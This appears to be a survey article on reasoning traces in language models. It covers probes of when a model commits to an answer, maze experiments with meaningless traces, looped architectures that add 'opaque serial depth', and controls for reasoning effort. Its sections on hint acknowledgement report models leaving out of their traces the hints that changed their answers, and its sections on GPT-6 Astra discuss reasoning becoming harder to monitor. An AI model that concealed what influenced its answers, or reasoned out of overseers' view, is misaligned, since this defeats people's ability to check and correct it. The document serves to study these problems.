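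By the end of the trace, the text has often stated the decision, so the late jump may come from the probe detecting that statement. The flat stretch before the jump is also inconclusive. Mendi and Bent's probes used one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes did barely better than chance in the middle of long traces, where probes that pooled many tokens succeeded. Mendi and Bent also had only 196 examples and four positions within the trace. They did find a modest early signal when they used complete conversations instead of the shortened ones in the main test.

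In their truncation test, cutting the trace in half changed 27.7% of decisions. That figure alone can mislead, because much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format, which made the model speak far more often. Using neutral filler of the same length instead of the real reasoning changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is the useful figure because it shows how much the first half of the reasoning pulled the model back towards its normal choice. The content therefore had a real but modest effect on the decision.

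### What is the probe reading?

When a model compares several options in its written reasoning, it has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may detect this upcoming word and that researchers may mistake it for the model's final choice.

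Han and colleagues tested the idea on puzzles with several candidate answers, at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. The next mention and the final answer differ at that token, so a probe can't predict one by detecting the other. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. They also tested how well a probe could predict the final answer as the model approached writing it in its conclusion. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer and right 86% of the time one token before it.

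Both models either lacked a thinking mode or had it turned off, and they wrote their reasoning as ordinary text when asked. When Han and colleagues tested a reasoning model, a 7B version distilled from R1, the pattern looked the same, with the probe scoring 79% on the next option and 30% on the final one. But one control failed. Scrambling the labels for the next option should have lowered the probe's score to about 33%, but it still scored 43% because models tend to discuss options in order. Han and colleagues therefore withheld their verdict on that model, as the rules they had set beforehand required.

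Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model, gave the opposite result on MMLU questions. The probe beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer but by only 23 for the next mention, and it did well even before the trace had referred to any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, and Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result.

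Their objection therefore applies to only some of the evidence on early decisions. It is most serious for probes inside a trace where the model names its options as it goes. It matters less for probes at the last token before the trace, where the model is about to write an opening phrase rather than an answer. The main worry there is that the prompt reveals the answer, which a text-only classifier like Mendi and Bent's can check. Forced answers don't depend on a probe, and in Boppana and colleagues' study they gave much the same results as the probes.

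Han and colleagues also tried to steer the final answer and changed none in 400 attempts, so they draw no conclusion about cause. In a further exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The next name changed in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. This suggests that a passing mention of an option can change without affecting the decision.

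### Answering, calling a tool and abstaining

When a model answers a question from memory, it has mostly settled on the answer before it writes the reasoning. If the answer depends on intermediate results, the model works it out while writing, and the text after the commitment point mostly reports a decision already made. The evidence is fairly good, because experiments that probe the model's internal states, force it to answer early or damage its reasoning text support the same conclusion. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with short, checkable answers.

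A model can also stick to an early answer when its reasoning should change it. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the user should drive. The model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled responses under every prompt, with or without a trace. Most of the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared when the token limit was raised from 1,024 to 4,096, because the lower limit had cut off many traces before they gave an answer.

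This alone doesn't prove that the model had decided in advance, since it could have reached the same bad advice afresh each time. Jo also used a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations. Just before the advice appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. At the start of the response, it answered "walk" in only 6 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking, so the evidence that the model decided before any reasoning is weak.

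For tool calls, the model usually leans strongly toward calling or not calling before the trace begins, but the trace can still shift that leaning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that turning on thinking in Qwen3 models nearly eliminated unnecessary calls but made the models miss more of the necessary ones, under every prompt wording tested. Steering can also flip these decisions in ordinary chat models, as *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found with Llama-3.1-8B. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering suppressed calls best when the model could manage without a tool, and less well when it needed to look something up or ask the user.

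Editing the words of the trace can also change the action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers changed "turn left" to "turn right" in a navigation model's reasoning, and its decision matched the edited text. The paper acknowledges that the model may only have copied the direction. Copying would still count as gating, because the text controlled the action, but it wouldn't show that the model had followed the argument.

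When a model decides to abstain depends most on what it is abstaining from. Qwen3-8B seems to decide to stay silent late in the trace. Without a trace, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have kept quiet. With a trace, it spoke at 23% of them, but it also missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%. In this case, having a trace clearly changes what the model does, even though the content of any particular trace has only a modest effect.

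The evidence on refusing a request is more mixed. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models. They tested refusal, flattery, obedience to planted instructions and three other behaviours. Depending on the model and the test, 23% to 88% of prompts produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't. For those prompts, the decision was still open when the trace began. Kortukov and colleagues treat the other prompts, where all ten responses agreed, as decided before the reasoning, but a model might need its trace to reach a decision and still reach the same one every time. Ten samples also have about a 60% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time.

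They then resampled from the end of each sentence to see how the odds of compliance changed, which tests whether text the model wrote itself can gate the decision. Sentences that considered complying or refusing often shifted the outcome. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after one that began "Alright, so I need to". With ten samples for each, a gap of that size could easily be chance. If it is real, the wording of the trace can gate a refusal, as well as the reasons it gives.

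## How much of the work is done in the words?

Cutting or damaging a reasoning trace often changes a model's answer, so the model does use the text, though perhaps not its meaning. Someone who reads "Let me try the other route" assumes that the model then tries another route and that the answer depends on what it finds. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that nothing guarantees this. Training favours whatever text makes a correct answer more likely. The text may resemble human scratch work only because the model learned from human writing.

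### Mazes with traces that a program can check

Nobody can mechanically check whether ten pages of R1's English form a valid derivation, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models on a task where every line of the trace has an exact meaning. The models had to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search algorithm solving it, and the path the algorithm found. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so earlier training could not confound the results.

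The algorithm, A*, keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It gives each cell *n* a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is 4 steps from the start and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal has a score *g* + *h* of 4 + 5 = 9. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. The trace has one entry for each operation. For example, "create 5 7 c4 c5" adds the cell at column 5, row 7 to the open list, with *g* = 4 and *h* = 5.

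A program checks a model's trace by replaying it one operation at a time. It rejects the trace at the first illegal operation, such as opening a wall cell or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer. The researchers checked the path separately.

One model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues treat anything below 100% as a sign that valid traces don't reliably accompany correct answers. That is a strict standard, but correct paths had valid traces much less often on harder mazes. In a separate run with 50,000 training mazes, the researchers tested the model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training set. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only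 51.8% of those correct paths had a valid trace.

The researchers then gave each training maze the trace from a different maze, but kept the correct path as the answer.

| Training examples | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The checker rejected every trace written by the model trained on swapped traces, as expected, because each described a search through a different maze. Yet that model was eight times as accurate as one trained without traces. In a second pair of models, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces was 89.1% accurate and the one trained on correct traces was 56.2% accurate. Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on only one type, so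 Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on the path, raised accuracy but didn't make the traces more valid. The accuracy of the swapped model in the table rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its traces were still all invalid. In the model trained on correct traces of randomly walled grids, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

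Trace length was also a poor guide to problem difficulty. On familiar mazes, the model trained on correct traces wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind of maze. The researchers also gave the model 100 trivial problems with the start and goal in open space. It solved five, and in many of the others it wrote search steps until it reached the length limit.

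### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues, including several of the *Beyond Semantics* researchers, apply this lesson to large models. They argue, for example, that two studies described earlier find patterns in the text without showing that those patterns produce the answer: Marjanović and colleagues' account of R1's reasoning cycles and Kim and colleagues' "societies of thought".

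They make a similar point about R1's "aha moment". A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened in their mind. They argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs from the last only because the text contains one more token. This goes too far, because Boppana and colleagues' probes and Ward and colleagues' steering vectors both loosely connect words of doubt or backtracking to the model's activations, even if the words aren't reliable reports of those activations.

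The same group also studied how people respond to traces. When it trained smaller models on several kinds of trace, R1's long, meandering ones produced the most accurate models, but human readers rated them the least interpretable. In another experiment, people who had no way of checking a model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw its reasoning or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the answer by outside means, and that making traces look more human is dangerous.

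They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer given *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer given *T*)

On this view, the model learns during training to write a useful *A* for each task, and the inequality can hold even if *A* makes no sense to a reader.

Their claim is narrower than their title. They say reasoning tokens don't have to mean anything to a reader, though some may. They exempt tool calls, which another program has to understand, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model itself. This makes the position hard to refute, because finding many meaningful traces wouldn't show that traces have to be meaningful. It also means the maze experiments can't settle how often large models' traces mean what they appear to.

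### From mazes to large models

The model trained on swapped traces never saw a trace that matched its maze, so using the contents would not have helped it in training. Its results show that a model *can* benefit from a trace that is meaningless to readers, but R1 learned from text in which the steps usually do bear on the problem. Maze answers are also unusual because the path is itself a list of moves. Even with a useless trace, the model still writes the solution step by step and can build each move on the ones before it.

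Valmeekam and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B. They trained separate copies on 50,000 mazes, with the traces in structured English, and tested the copies on several kinds of maze.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |
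| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |

Training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model, so the researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models. But training on paths alone also greatly improved on the untrained model, and it is the fairer baseline. Compared with paths alone, swapped traces gave no benefit on any of the three kinds of maze, while correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%. The meaning of the trace therefore did matter in the one pretrained model they tested, Qwen3-8B, though even correct traces hurt performance on the cave-like mazes. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B's original training may also have included mazes.

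The stronger reply comes from problems too long to solve in one pass. In He and colleagues' rearrangement task, for example, models did no better than guessing once filler replaced their running results. On such problems, the model relies on the intermediate results in its text, and those results need to be correct.

This still doesn't prove that the text means what it seems to mean, since a private code could carry the same results just as well as English. Editing a trace can show that a particular model depends on particular content for a particular task. Showing that the trace mentions everything that influenced the answer requires a different kind of test.

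### Influences that the trace leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention a hint that changes their answer. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question normally, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one option. Some hints said a Stanford professor favoured the option, and others placed the answer in what looked like data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and R1 in 39%.

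The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief. Anthropic suspected that models would mention hints more often if they had to rely more on their traces, so it gave a version of Claude further reinforcement learning on hard maths and programming problems. The rate of acknowledgement rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

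These numbers come from older models, and newer ones have scored higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or came as the user's own suggestion (53.9%). Training method and developer predicted the rate better than model size did.

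R1 was one of the 12 models, and it scored well above the 39% that Anthropic had measured. The same model is very unlikely to have become more forthcoming, so some of the apparent progress since 2025 must come from how researchers score the traces. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparing models within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing them across studies.

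Both studies used questions that a model can often answer without a trace, and Anthropic warns that harder tasks might require a model to put more of its real reasoning into words. A trace that omits a hint is incomplete, but its other steps may still have helped produce the answer. The hint test measures omission and doesn't measure what share of the computation takes place in the text.

### Running the same layers again

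The share of the work done in words also depends on the network's design. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its intermediate results back through the same layers before it produces the next token.

Raschka explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs through them twice, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation. A conventional 44-layer model would need about as much computation but would have to store twice as many layer weights. ByteDance's Ouro makes four passes through 48 layers, the equivalent of 192 layers. The idea dates back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Experiments that Raschka reviews suggest that looping barely changes how much a model can memorise but improves its performance on multi-step maths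 problems.

A looped model can still write a trace, but its loops add computation between written tokens, where nobody can read it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to measure this "opaque serial depth", based on a definition by researchers at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token. A longer trace doesn't increase it, because each new token is a readable point in the chain. Running Nanbeige's layers twice roughly doubles it.

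### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers criticised the report as alarmist and said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it.

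OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would fit a model that loops twice through a GPT-4-sized stack of layers, but also one that makes a single pass through twice as many layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the company's reasoning models as trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. Its description of that training doesn't mention looping.

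Astra can do substantial work without writing out its reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 sets of tasks with an instruction to answer immediately, and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) The researchers estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. They put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

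The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks that it might fail. A curve fitted to the real short-answer results alone gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. Different assumptions about these tasks gave central estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The researchers also cite an estimate of 30 minutes from the UK AI Security Institute, based only on maths.

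The raw scores don't depend on imaginary tasks, although the researchers used a different prompt for Astra than for GPT-5.5:

| Tasks answered with no trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

A single time horizon doesn't show how much the ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace varies by task. Without a trace, Astra does well on graduate-level science questions but fails most sudoku puzzles. Sudoku requires a long series of dependent deductions, which is where one would expect written steps to matter most.

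The same researchers also added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as meaningless filler. Astra's score on competition maths rose by 12.4 percentage points, though filler made little difference on most of the other tasks they tried. The numbers were unrelated to the problems, so the gain probably came from the extra computation they allowed. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write rows of dots, which barely helped. Astra's result is good evidence for Kambhampati and colleagues' view that tokens can help without meaning anything. But a transformer processes its prompt all at once, so filler there allows more parallel computation without the longer chain of steps that a written trace provides.

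### Why the traces are getting shorter

Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Critics of recurrent depth blame the architecture, because the model doesn't need to write down what it works out in its loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning but leaves open how large a step.

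Raschka attributes most of the trend toward shorter written reasoning to greater ability, since better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and few people would say that this makes Sol much less interpretable. He grants that extra loops could replace some written reasoning, but says that making a model larger would have the same effect. Pachocki also attributes the trend to causes other than architecture.

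No public experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. Such an experiment would have to compare two models that differ only in their loops, at the same accuracy. The nearest test Raschka describes used a related design, which feeds the model's final internal state for one token into its processing of the next. A small base model with this feedback wrote shorter traces on MATH-500 and was at least as accurate, but the difference disappeared after instruction tuning.

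Depth probably doesn't fully explain the jump in what Astra can do without a reasoning trace, since Pachocki's figure, a factor of two, is small compared with that jump. Depth could still be an important part of the explanation, because in He and colleagues' small models, doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number of moves a model could track without writing.

Both sides agree that more of the work now happens between the tokens, but they differ over what comes next. Developers can't raise a model's ability at will, but they can add loops. Raschka describes a research model that can run 8, 32 or 64 loops per token, depending on a setting. Several of the experts Kahn cites were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

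## How is the amount of thinking set?

Developers and customers usually control how much a reasoning model thinks by changing the length of its trace, not the number of loops per token. Software can cut the trace off, or the user can ask for a length in the prompt. The developer can train the model to respond to an effort setting, or let the model choose how much to think. A separate program can watch the trace and end it. Products combine these methods. For example, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 includes an effort level and a cap on tokens, and the model chooses how much to think within them.

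### Cutting a trace short or making it longer

A hard cap is the simplest control. The server counts tokens and stops the model at the limit. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a page for developers, warns that this cutoff doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking, so the model doesn't shorten its reasoning as the limit approaches. Reasoning tokens count towards the cap, so the model can reach it before writing any of the answer. The customer then pays for hidden reasoning and gets no answer. OpenAI advises developers who are new to its models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

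*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows that a tight token cap can badly distort a test. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned on, was limited to 256 tokens per GSM8K problem. On average it used all 256 on the trace and none on the answer, and it scored 8.4%. That score barely measures the model's ability at arithmetic, so Verma recommends reporting the share of responses that hit the cap alongside any accuracy figure.

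A gentler method ends the trace but lets the response continue. When the trace reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that closes it, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. *s1*, a paper from January 2025, combined this with a way to lengthen the trace and called the combination budget forcing. If the model is about to close its trace too early, the software blocks the closing marker and appends "Wait", and the model continues. The researchers used budget forcing on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on only 1,000 worked traces.

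Budget forcing enforces a limit exactly and needs no extra training, but it does not depend on what the trace contains. The software adds "Wait" to a finished solution whether or not the solution is correct.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

A user can also ask the model to keep its reasoning under a certain number of tokens. Verma tried this with two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, repeating each test with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens the models used, and the error is (used − requested) / requested.

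| Model | Requested | Used | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Verma concludes that a prompted budget is only advisory, because each model drifted towards the length the problems seemed to need. At the tightest setting, Qwen3-8B exceeded the limit on 82.5% of problems. The evidence is weaker at the loosest setting, because a model that uses 735 tokens has obeyed a prompt that sets an upper limit of 1,024. The requests also had some effect, since quadrupling the limit raised Qwen3-8B's token use by 70% and the larger model's by 42%. But anyone who relied on the 256-token request to control costs would have paid for far more reasoning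 than they asked for, and Verma recommends a hard cap or a forced end for cost control.

Newer models don't necessarily follow such requests better. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 usually complied with a line such as "answer directly without deliberating." In Anthropic's tests, the same kind of line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A developer who had paired that line with a small token cap could start getting empty answers after switching to the new model. Anthropic advises deleting the line and lowering the effort level.

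### How a model learns effort levels

An effort level is a word such as "low" or "high" that the model has learned to associate with a way of working. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a guide to its programming assistant, the model receives the level in the request, alongside the prompt. The model learned during training how to behave at each level, so the same weights are used for all of them.

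Anthropic's guide doesn't give the rewards behind this training. A common approach in published research is to subtract a penalty for length, and to make the penalty depend on the instruction in the prompt:

reward = correctness − λ × (tokens / 1,000)

Here correctness is 1 or 0, and λ is large when the prompt asks for low effort and small when it asks for high effort. Suppose that on some problem the model is right 60% of the time with a 2,000-token trace and 80% of the time with a 6,000-token one. The average rewards for two illustrative values of λ are:

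| Effort in the prompt | λ | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 |

Training therefore favours the short trace when the prompt asks for low effort and the long one when it asks for high effort. If the problem were so easy that both traces were right 95% of the time, the short trace would receive a higher reward at either effort level. A model trained this way should learn to keep its reasoning short on easy questions, even at high effort. OpenAI says its own models do this, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level.

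With the penalty, GRPO updates the weights even when every trace in a group is correct, because the shorter traces score above the average and the model learns to be brief. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so λ cancels out when all the answers are correct, and the pressure to be brief is equally strong at low and high effort. A developer who wants the effort levels to differ on easy problems has to change that division or design the penalty differently.

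Developers can use the same idea to train a model to keep to a requested number of tokens. *L1*, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, puts a target length in each training prompt and penalises the model for missing it. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answer, which may be why Verma's models followed the requested number so loosely.

Adaptive thinking lets the model choose whether to think at all. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance for this choice. According to its July 2026 documentation, Claude may skip thinking on simple requests at low or medium effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at the two levels above. The model can also think between tool calls, after reading each result, so the amount of thinking can change between steps of a task.

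The effort level is part of the model's input, so changing it partway through a conversation can raise the cost. Providers store the computation for text that a model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, so on these models changing it makes some of the stored computation unusable, and the company suggests picking one level per conversation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a way to avoid this. The developer adds the new level as a later item in the conversation, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. The new level applies until another item replaces it.

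### What the providers offer

The large providers have moved from token counts to named levels. Developers could give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a thinking budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens, though Google called this a soft limit that the model might not match exactly. In November 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a "thinking level" for Gemini 3 and later models. Setting a fixed thinking budget for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error.

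Open-weight models have similar controls. Tinfoil, a company that hosts them, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason and default to the maximum setting, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept only low, medium and high. The table compares settings across providers, where "xhigh" means extra high.

| Model | Effort settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
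| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| GLM-5.3 | low is the lightest, max the heaviest | max |

OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists the same five effort levels as for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI suggests low effort for work such as drafting and customer support, and recommends xhigh only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

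Effort levels aren't standardized across models. "Medium" on a Gemini model and "medium" on a GPT model may produce different amounts of reasoning, and no level corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. Defaults differ even within one company. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Fable 5.2 to high, so a developer who switches from Opus to Fable without setting a level gets more effort, with a different cost and speed, and no error message.

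OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work to produce one answer and OpenAI charges for all the tokens used. This mode is separate from effort, so a customer can combine pro mode with medium effort, or standard mode with high effort.

### Effort beyond the trace

According to Anthropic, when a model works as an agent in Claude Code, the effort setting affects how much it reasons, how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At high effort, the model is more likely to run the tests and recheck its work. At low effort, it tends to ask the user for missing context rather than use tokens to find it.

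If a programmer asks for a bug fix, a model at low effort might read one file, make the change and report back. At high effort, it might plan to investigate three possible causes, read the files related to each, and run the tests after the fix. The plan can change as results come in. If the first investigation finds the bug, the model will typically skip the other two, so a high setting doesn't force it to use all the tokens it could.

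Anthropic uses this distinction to advise users on what to change after a failure. If the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, they should raise the effort. If it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, they should choose a more capable model.

Higher effort can also bring in more instances of the model. In an agentic coding product at settings such as xhigh and max, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start subagents, which are further instances that work on part of a task, to review its own work. Fable 5.1 did not do this when given the same work. Subagents can account for much of a session's bill, and a customer who looked only at the length of the main trace would miss that cost.

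This makes effort harder to study than a thinking budget. An agent may do better at high effort because it reasoned longer, or because it ran a test and read the error message, which is feedback from outside the model rather than self-critique.

### A stopping rule with a limit on risk

A program can monitor the trace and stop it when a condition is met, instead of using an amount set in advance. Boppana and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues built probe-based exits that work this way, but someone still has to choose the confidence threshold for stopping. The same threshold, such as 0.9, may correspond to very different error rates on different signals. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) let the user choose an acceptable error rate and calculate the thresholds from it.

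Their program pauses after each paragraph of the trace, forces an answer, and records a signal such as the model's confidence in that answer. If confidence reaches an upper threshold, the program stops the trace and returns the answer. If confidence falls to a lower threshold, the program gives up on the question, on the grounds that more reasoning is unlikely to help.

The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer. A fixed one would catch only traces whose confidence dropped, and many hopeless traces just wander without making progress. Wang and colleagues use an S-shaped curve:

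lower threshold = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(*w* − *sB*)))

Here *w* is the number of tokens so far and *B* is the maximum. The threshold rises from about *l* to about *u*, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets where the midpoint falls. With *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *B* = 10,000, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.3 would end after about 4,300 tokens.

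The program needs a set of questions with known answers, called a validation set, to choose the thresholds. It tries many thresholds on these questions and measures the error rate for each. It then adds a safety margin, which is larger for a small validation set because a threshold can look good on a few questions by luck. It picks the threshold that wastes the fewest tokens among those that still meet the user's target.

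The guarantee has this form:

P(risk ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The user sets ε, the acceptable risk, and δ is the chance that an unlucky validation set leads to thresholds whose risk exceeds ε. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a user can't rely on it to judge whether any particular answer is right.

It also depends on what counts as risk. For the upper threshold, the risk is the share of *all* questions on which the program stops with confidence and gives a wrong answer. Suppose ε is 5%, and the program stops confidently on 40 out of 100 questions and gets 5 of those wrong. The risk is 5%, which meets the target, but one in eight of the confident answers is wrong. For the lower threshold, the risk measures lost opportunities. If the program abandons a question that the model would have answered correctly at half of the remaining steps, that question adds 0.5 to the total before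 averaging.

The mathematics requires that new questions resemble those in the validation set, and that risk moves in one direction as a threshold changes. Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold before the lower one, which they admit makes the method somewhat less rigorous. The bound on the upper risk could fail if the lower threshold removed more solvable questions than unsolvable ones, though they think this would happen only if the validation set were extremely different from real use.

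The procedure was tested with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using 50 problems for validation and 40 random splits. The measured risk stayed below the target with the safety margin, but many runs exceeded the target without it, especially for the lower threshold. The lower threshold became less reliable when the validation traces were short and the test traces long, as expected for a curve tied to the number of tokens.

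The lower threshold saved the most tokens when the model couldn't solve many of the questions. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, the upper threshold alone gave most of the savings. When at least half were unsolvable, confidence in many traces never reached the upper threshold, so they ran to the maximum length. Adding the lower threshold in these cases cut the token count at similar accuracy. All these tests used maths and science questions. Wang and colleagues say that existing confidence signals don't yet work for tasks with less structured answers.

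### Two ways to detect that the answer has settled

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, train a classifier to recognise when the model has reached the answer it will eventually give. They collected complete traces, then had another reasoning model find where the final answer first appeared. In the workshop trace, that is the first 11:45, since the earlier 11:55 is a candidate that the model later drops. The classifier is a single transformer layer, copied from the reasoning model's last layer, with a small output added. It predicts at every token whether the answer has appeared, and the program ends the trace when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

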